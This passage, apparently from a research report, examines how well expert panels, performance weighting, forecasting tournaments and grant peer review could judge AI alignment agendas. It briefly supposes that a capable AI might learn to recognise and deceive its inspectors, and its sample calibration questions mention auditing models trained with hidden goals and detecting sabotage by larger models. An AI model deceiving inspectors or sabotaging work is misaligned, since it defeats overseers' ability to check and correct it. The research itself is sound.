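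Which expert the method ranks best can also depend on the calibration questions used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights a study produces.

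Even so, the differences between experts are usually too large to be due to chance. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the experts' answers 1,000 times for each study. If 15 experts answer ten questions, each shuffle randomly assigns the 15 answers to each question among 15 imaginary experts. This spreads the bad answers around, and a few of them are enough to ruin an otherwise good score. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

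The shuffling test detects anything that affects all of a person's answers, not only skill. If the correct answers to the calibration questions share a cause, such as the pace of AI progress, habitual optimism can look like skill.

The model's developers did much of this testing. Cooke co-wrote both of the large comparisons, and Thomas Mazzuchi worked on Eggstaff's study and the most recent one. Outsiders got the weaker results, but they used the biased one-at-a-time test, and Colson and Cooke found that some of Lin and Cheng's figures did not match the published ones. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The main comparisons also use the same score to evaluate the weights that the weights are designed to improve. Eggstaff's team tried a different measure and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions, although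 all the predictions came from the same 62 studies.

### Optimised and simpler weights

More recent evidence suggests that the usual version of the method puts too much weight on a few experts. In October 2026 Calleo published simulations of panels with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, some of which depended on a common cause. Some simulated experts were well calibrated, while others were biased or overconfident. The panels answered 40 new questions, and Calleo measured their errors with a standard score for percentiles.

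The optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and the pool's error score ranged from about 6 per cent lower than with equal weights to 1 per cent higher. Weighting every expert in proportion to her score, with no cut-off, made the error score 16 to 19 per cent lower than with equal weights. These simpler weights spread influence over the equivalent of about three or four experts. Correcting the calibration scores to account for related questions made them fairer to the experts but did not improve the pooled answers.

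Calleo gave each simulated expert the same habits on the new questions as on the old ones, so the simulation assumes that skill carries over. It can show how best to use lasting skill, but it can't test whether real experts have it.

Calibration questions are often related. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, 21 calibration questions about attacks and conflicts in different regions and periods carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had a statistical accuracy below 0.001, yet optimisation gave one of them 98 per cent of the weight. When every expert scores this poorly, improving their answers matters more than identifying the best expert.

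### Calibration questions for an alignment panel

An alignment panel would have no trouble finding questions with answers that will soon be available. The organisers could ask for the usual three percentiles on questions like these:

1. A laboratory has finished an unpublished test in which auditors examined 40 models, 20 of them trained to pursue a hidden goal. How many of the 20 did the auditors identify?
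2. An independent team has tried to reproduce 30 published findings about the inner workings of language models. How many did it reproduce?
3. A developer will soon report how well a small model detects sabotage by a larger one. What percentage of attempts will it catch if it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest work?
4. A team has applied a new safety method to a model it was already training. By what percentage did the method increase the cost of training?
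5. A method halved the rate of dishonest answers in one model. The same team has repeated the experiment on a model trained with ten times as much computing power. What percentage of the original improvement remained?

Two or three questions of each kind would give the panel 10 to 15. The questions should come from several laboratories, and nobody on the panel should have seen the results. The fifth kind is closest to what a funder wants to know, because it is about how well a method still works after a jump in capability.

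### Whether the skill would carry over

The main reason to use these scores is that experts are often overconfident. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of their 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, so even specialists usually judge their own uncertainty poorly. The shuffling test suggests that some experts are consistently better at this than others. An expert whose ranges miss most of the results on next year's models has given the panel no reason to trust her narrow ranges for systems several generations later. Good near-term scores would be weaker evidence than poor ones, but they would at least show that an expert knows the methods and can quantify her uncertainty sensibly.

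Every test with held-back questions weighted the experts on some calibration questions and checked the result on other calibration questions. Colson and Cooke note that the quantities a study is meant to estimate are rarely observed. The 42 wins in 49 studies are therefore evidence that skill on some questions about a field carries over to similar questions about it. They are much weaker evidence that it carries over to a different kind of question about events decades ahead.

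Ice-sheet experts have also had to make very long forecasts. The ice sheets of 2100 will obey the same physics as today's, so knowledge of current melting should be relevant. A very capable AI system, however, might behave differently from its predecessors because it has learned to recognise and deceive its inspectors. Two researchers could agree on every result expected in the next two years and still disagree completely about what happens later. Their calibration scores would then be equal, so the test would not help in choosing between them.

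Weighting by test scores can do harm if the scores differ for some other reason. In the earlier example, Ruth got 99.6 per cent of the weight and Owen 0.4 per cent, based on ten questions. Suppose Ruth gives an agenda a 0.1 per cent chance of working on highly capable systems, and Owen gives it 10 per cent. Their combined estimate is 0.14 per cent with these weights and about 5 per cent with equal weights. Weighting by ten questions about current models would therefore lower the agenda's estimated value by a factor of 36, even if Ruth scored better only because she was more careful about next year's test results.

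Performance weights seem sensible for milestones that resemble the calibration questions, preferably without an optimised cut-off. For the effect on far more capable systems, the panel could report each expert's answer separately or use equal weights. To check how quickly skill fades, it could also ask about the next two generations of models and see whether the experts who did best on the first also did best on the second. Even if they did, superhuman systems would still be far beyond those two generations, but the result would be better evidence than the field has now.

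### Panels on AI and cybercrime

Two recent panels assessed how AI affects cybercrime using the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. The panels considered misuse rather than alignment, but the problem was similar because the experts had to use test results to judge events that had not happened.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour pilot. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of creating working malware without a language model. They then described five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, they asked how likely the group was to succeed with a model that could solve that exercise but none harder. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two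 experts who had misunderstood the task.

Two groups of experts worked from identical materials but reached different conclusions. For the fourth exercise, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, while the two in the other both said 33 per cent. One expert had moved from 40 to 55 per cent during the discussion. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second argued that real malware development is much messier than an isolated exercise. An expert's final answer may therefore have depended partly on which group she joined. Murray and colleagues describe no calibration questions, so there is no independent reason in the pilot to prefer either group.

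In a later, larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The nine estimated ten quantities in a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, for several levels of AI ability. People with a strong forecasting record led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. The researchers then gave all nine experts equal weight when they simulated the total risk.

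Murray and colleagues checked experts against one another rather than against known answers. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They acknowledge that this does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert who alone was right, and gave narrow ranges because she knew it, would score badly.

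Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had not considered the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Calibration questions might have revealed these problems earlier. Many could be written about cybersecurity, for example on the next model's score on a published hacking test, although historical records of attacks are less reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who warned that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. Jackson and colleagues also observe that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on, as is the case for most questions about superhuman AI.

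### Language models as experts

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, several researchers have tried using language models as panel members. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk. The model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help criminals less, which contradicted its instructions.

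In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared language models' estimates with measured results as well as human opinion. Using three published cybersecurity tests, they hid one AI agent's success rate at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the typical error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other results as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

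The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the test. On one of the three tests, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A funder asking about far more capable systems needs the same kind of extrapolation.

The comparison with human panels supports the same conclusion. On the malware questions from the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the first human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. But agreement with an untested group is weak evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median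 of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

The opinions of five simulated experts are not independent. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points after discussion, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. Adding models is therefore a better way to get varied opinions than adding characters.

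If the language models differ in quality, calibration questions can help to weight them. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to language models answering multiple-choice exam questions, using a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one that gives it 0.4. This penalizes weaker performance much less than Cooke's classical model does.

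Weighting raised accuracy on the harder exam from 86.0 to 88.0 per cent for three strong models, and from 83.8 to 87.8 per cent for a mixed group of seven. On the easier exam the three strong models gained almost nothing. The best single model in the mixed group scored 88.0 per cent on the harder exam, so the weights mostly kept weaker models from lowering the group's accuracy. Zheng and Zhang validated the method on exam questions with settled answers, which resemble questions about the future of alignment even less than the calibration questions given to human experts do.

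Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted simulated experts because there was a lack of evidence that their estimates are valid, though there was strong interest in testing them. An alignment panel could already use them to find badly worded questions and fix these before the human experts see them. In the ransomware study, experts were told in the briefing that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. One question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay, but when Lorenz and Fritz gave it to language models, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two numbers. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median.

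## Expert technology forecasts compared with what happened

Tests on held-back calibration questions cover only those whose answers analysts could get quickly. A harder test is to compare the forecasts people actually wanted with what happened. Enough time has passed to do this for some forecasts in energy and AI.

### Energy costs

Governments ask experts what energy technologies will cost, partly to decide which research to fund. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared experts' cost forecasts for six technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also tested simple models that extrapolate past costs. Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount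 ever built doubles. If that percentage is 20, a device that costs £100 now will cost £80 after one doubling and £64 after two.

The models predicted 2019 technology costs better than the experts did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, the experts' and the models' medians were both above the actual cost, so progress was faster than either had predicted.

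Solar power and onshore wind were among the technologies that got cheaper faster than expected. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* puts the decline in solar costs at about 15 per cent a year, or 80 per cent over a decade. The large models used to plan energy policy had assumed 2.6 per cent a year, or 23 per cent over a decade. Fear of ridicule may have made experts cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir said in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in ten years.

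Meng and colleagues think forecasters missed a structural change across the whole energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. One such change can make many forecasts wrong at once, so five misses out of six are weaker evidence than five unrelated misses would be. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. The researchers therefore don't conclude that models will usually beat experts. For a new technology with no cost data, experts may be the only source of forecasts.

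### Asking wind experts twice

Researchers asked 163 wind power specialists in 2015 and 140 in 2020 similar questions about future costs. Each specialist gave a median estimate, a low estimate with a 10 per cent chance that costs would fall below it, and a high estimate with a 10 per cent chance that costs would exceed it.

Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity fell by 28 to 36 per cent for onshore wind and by 28 to 49 per cent for offshore wind. Both falls were far larger than the typical expert had expected in 2015, even in the low-cost case. Cheap finance and materials explained only a small part of the error. The organisers also attributed it to new auctions, which pushed developers to cut costs, and to turbines that grew faster than the experts had predicted.

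Extrapolation would have done no better than the experts for onshore wind. Its cost had historically fallen by 10 to 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 it fell by 35 to 46 per cent per doubling. The experts' knowledge was most useful for offshore wind, because the past trend was about to reverse. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further rises. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling, though they badly underestimated how fast.

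The experts whose 2015 forecasts proved more accurate had predicted lower costs and left a wider gap between their low and median estimates. For offshore wind, a hand-picked group of leading experts did better than the rest. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no difference to accuracy.

The 2020 group expected roughly the same percentage falls in cost as the 2015 group, but from a much lower starting point. Its median estimates for 2050 were therefore 43 to 54 per cent lower than the 2015 group's. The organisers point out that five years is too short to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

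### How the choice of experts affects confidence

Experts' ranges also depend on who they are and how researchers question them. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and lower best-case costs than those who answered by post or online. Academics and public-sector experts were generally less confident than those in private companies, and Americans less confident than Europeans, although these differences varied by technology.

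Nemet and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, and a wider range is not always better. But the more accurate wind experts also gave low estimates of cost with wide ranges. This is a modest reason to interview an alignment panel in person. The evidence comes from comparing separate studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the effect.

Experts also became less certain when they assumed higher public spending on research. This affects any panel that asks for forecasts with and without a grant. Suppose an inspection tool is good enough to use if it catches more than 80 of 100 faulty models. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number caught are 30, 45 and 60 without a grant, and 25, 50 and 90 with one. Her median rises by five, but the chance of a usable tool rises from about 2.5 to 16 per cent, assuming her probability is spread evenly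 within each interval. A funder who looked only at medians, or who treated the wider range as a defect, would miss most of the grant's value.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier forecasting questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions.

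Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
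| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a similar difference. Superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023 by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

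The four results in the table are weaker evidence for asking specialists than they seem, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who was generally optimistic about AI would have scored well on all four. Steinhardt's questions covered some of the same years and the same unexpectedly fast improvement. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

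The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

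Most individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

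The Forecasting Research Institute's most important result for an alignment funder is that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk. Weighting forecasters by short-term accuracy would therefore not have favoured either higher or lower risk estimates.

The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

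### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts of benchmarks were better. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly with a few years' experience in AI, predicted the best scores of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results. (OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so later respondents had seen higher scores on two of the tests.)

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
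|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. An alignment panel that can forecast how a method will score on a new safety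 test may therefore be wrong about whether developers will use it.

People with different long-term views again had similar short-term accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later.

Even a good forecaster's predictions can soon prove too low. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, came third out of the 421. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest "50 per cent time horizon" of any model that year would be 24 hours, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Within weeks she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In November METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours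 on a new, harder set of tasks.

A large expert panel expected slower progress than occurred. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, it asked about the stricter 80 per cent time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

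The experts gave even odds that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. METR's November report found that 50 per cent horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a very similar trend for 80 per cent horizons. At that rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have taken about five months to grow from 3.1 hours to eight, reaching that mark in late 2026. The comparison is rough because the test changed, but the experts' date was probably years too late.

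### Ice sheets in 2100

Some forecasts cannot be checked for decades, even if analysts test the experts carefully. In 2012 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked a panel of glaciologists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea level by 2100, and weighted the experts by their answers to calibration questions. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes a second panel from 2018, in which eight of the 22 experts received weight.

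The first panel assumed warming of about 3.5°C and gave a median rise of 29 centimetres, with a 95th percentile of 84 centimetres. The second panel gave a median of 18 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 73 for warming of 2°C, and a median of 43 and a 95th percentile of 170 for 5°C. Interpolating linearly to 3.5°C gives roughly 30 and 120. This comparison is crude because the panels' questions and periods differed, but it suggests the median hardly changed while the 95th percentile rose by more than 40 per cent.

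Bamber and colleagues attribute the wider range to better research. Scientists had found new ways ice might collapse, such as the failure of tall ice cliffs, but could not say how likely they were. The researchers call this "negative learning" and say it is not unusual. The experts did come closer to agreement about Greenland, where 18 of the 22 now thought that outside causes, rather than natural variation, largely or entirely explained the faster ice loss. They remained evenly split on West Antarctica.

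Nobody yet knows whether the second panel was more accurate than the first. The upper estimate moved a long way in six years despite good calibration scores. Researchers also disagreed about how to pool the first panel's answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied to criticism from Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, but no measurement could settle the argument.

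Later official projections are also forecasts, so they can't settle the question either, but they offer a useful way to present such doubts. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* explains that the UN's climate panel gives one range for processes that scientists understand fairly well and a separate high-impact projection that also includes less understood processes. An alignment panel could likewise give one estimate for faults it can study in current models and another for deception by much more capable models.

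### From costs and benchmarks to alignment agendas

The record of energy and AI forecasts gives an alignment panel good reason to expect its ranges to be too narrow, but it does not show which way to correct the medians. Wind power and AI benchmarks advanced faster than experts expected, while hydrogen and carbon removal advanced more slowly, so doubling the expected rate of progress would have improved some of these forecasts and made others worse.

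Where past data exist, extrapolation is a strong alternative to expert judgment. Solar power has decades of cost data and many AI benchmarks have several years of scores, but there is no record of past successes and failures at aligning very capable systems. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a partial solution to missing data in energy research. Experts judge how complex a new technology is and how much it must be customised for each site, and analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar features. When researchers checked the method on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

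An alignment panel could ask similar questions, such as whether a method needs human labour for every model it checks. The panel has no older agendas with known final outcomes for comparison, so the answers would help only with intermediate results. A funder could start collecting data on those results now by repeating the same audit on every new generation of models. After a few rounds, the panel could add the extrapolated trend as another forecast and check whether the experts' forecasts are more accurate.

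Wind costs fell partly because governments changed how they bought power, but no single wind expert's forecast decided that. Forecasts of alignment agendas also affect what happens to the agendas, because a funder may read the panel's answers before deciding what to support. If the panel gives an agenda a 2 per cent chance and nobody funds it, the agenda will probably produce nothing, which will make the panel's record look better than it is. To find out how accurate the panel's low ratings are, a funder has to support some low-rated agendas, ideally chosen by lottery.

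Errors in forecasting AI progress matter even if a panel judges the alignment research correctly, because a method that is ready on schedule can still be too late if capable systems arrive early. The panel should ask each expert when the method will be ready, when they expect the systems it is meant for to arrive, and how useful it would be if those systems arrived in half that time.

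## How reliably panels rank research proposals

Most grant panels score proposals rather than make forecasts that anyone can check later, and the funder pays for the proposals with the best average scores. Researchers have tested this procedure by giving the same work to different reviewers and by comparing the scores of funded projects with what those projects produced. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and machine learning.

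### Different reviewers, same applications

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Between them, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. Neither their scores nor their written comments showed any agreement about which applications were better. The reviewers also differed over how much a given number of weaknesses should affect a score.

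Discussion can bring reviewers on the same panel into agreement without making separate panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four mock panels whose agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel would have rated the applications differently.

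The result applies only to strong applications, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. If the proposals are all about equally good, nearly all the variation comes from the reviewers, so reliability is low. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, shows this effect in a biomedical programme with 72 applications. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 across the whole range of applications, but some estimates fell to zero when only the best-scored fifth or fewer were included.

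Panels can raise reliability by adding reviewers. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies this formula to three levels of agreement from real studies.

| Applications | One reviewer | Three | Six | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong NIH applications | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
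| Biomedical programme, full range | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The top row comes from Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They had 412 scientists review 48 applications, with about 26 reviews per application. They estimated that a panel of three had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because past grants and papers are easy to count. O'Brien and colleagues' survey of AI safety research often had only three or four ratings per area.

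The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found more encouraging average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so replacing or retraining those who often disagree with others would achieve little. Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports better results, with high agreement among reviewers in a large European fellowship scheme.

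Reviewers agree more easily on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

### Two committees for one conference

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the repeat, the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

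| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of these decisions were close. The 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline.

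The committees agreed less when selection was stricter. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, about 3 per cent in each case, but only three papers were on both lists. The Alignment Project funded about 7 per cent of its applicants, so a second set of reviewers might well have chosen a rather different 60. Its reviewers had more time for each finalist than conference reviewers have for each paper, but nobody knows how much this helped.

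Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of a typical 2014 score was opinion that other reviewers did not share. They don't think a conference should try to eliminate this disagreement. Two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers make mistakes, varied ones at least don't exclude the same kind of work every time.

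### Whether scores predict results

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers they analysed, scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. The reviewers had been fairly good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking the best ones.

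The evidence on grants is similarly disputed. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores ten percentile points worse had about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications, even after adjusting for the field, the year and the applicant's record.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, but kept only the 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles because the NIH now seldom funds anything outside that range. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the best-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58 per cent chance of being funded, compared with 50 per cent under random selection.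 Seventeen per cent of the grants with a perfect score earned no citations.

Both findings can be true. In Fang and colleagues' sample, a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations on average, but the standard deviation between grants was around 600. That gap is easy to see across thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two particular grants will do better. Ranking strong proposals by score therefore helps an agency that makes thousands of awards somewhat, but does very little for an alignment funder choosing among a few finalists.

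Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded, so neither shows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Citations are also a poor guide to success in alignment, because hundreds of papers might cite a method for detecting deception that fails on the first model capable of evading it.

### Novel proposals

Alignment funders may have to pay for ideas that look strange, because many researchers doubt that the current ideas will be enough. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals among 142 expert evaluators, which produced 2,130 judgments. A proposal that was one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. This modest penalty could decide the outcome for a proposal close to the funding line. The experiment cannot show how many of the novel projects would have worked.

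Averaging reviewers' scores may further penalize novel proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically rely on the simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. Suppose three reviewers give an unusual proposal 10, 9 and 2, and a conventional one 7, 7 and 8. The conventional proposal wins by 7.3 to 7, although two of the three reviewers scored the unusual one higher.

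### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. 冯 (2026), in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese account of a *Nature* feature, describes several versions of this lottery and counts 11 new cases since 2022.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the mildest version of a funding lottery. Its statisticians estimate a range for each proposal's rank, and when a range crosses the funding line, the panel may decide by lot. As a rough calculation, if a three-reviewer average has a reliability of 0.51, its typical error is √(1 − 0.51) = 0.7 standard deviations of the panel's scores. The typical error in the gap between two proposals is √2 times as large, or about 1 standard deviation. Two proposals whose averages differ by that much could therefore easily be in the wrong order.

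The British Academy goes further with its small grants for the humanities and social sciences. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a lottery chooses among all those that pass (Research Information, *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*). *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with the Academy's other awards before and after the change. About 500 more people a year applied to the lottery scheme, with the largest proportional rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

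A German scheme holds the lottery before any review, and only the winners may submit a full application. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), the share of women among grant recipients rose from 38 to about 47 per cent, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68 per cent. But reviewers are best at screening out weak proposals, and under this design a weak proposal can beat a strong one in the draw. The design suits small grants, where reviewing every applicant would cost a large part of the budget.

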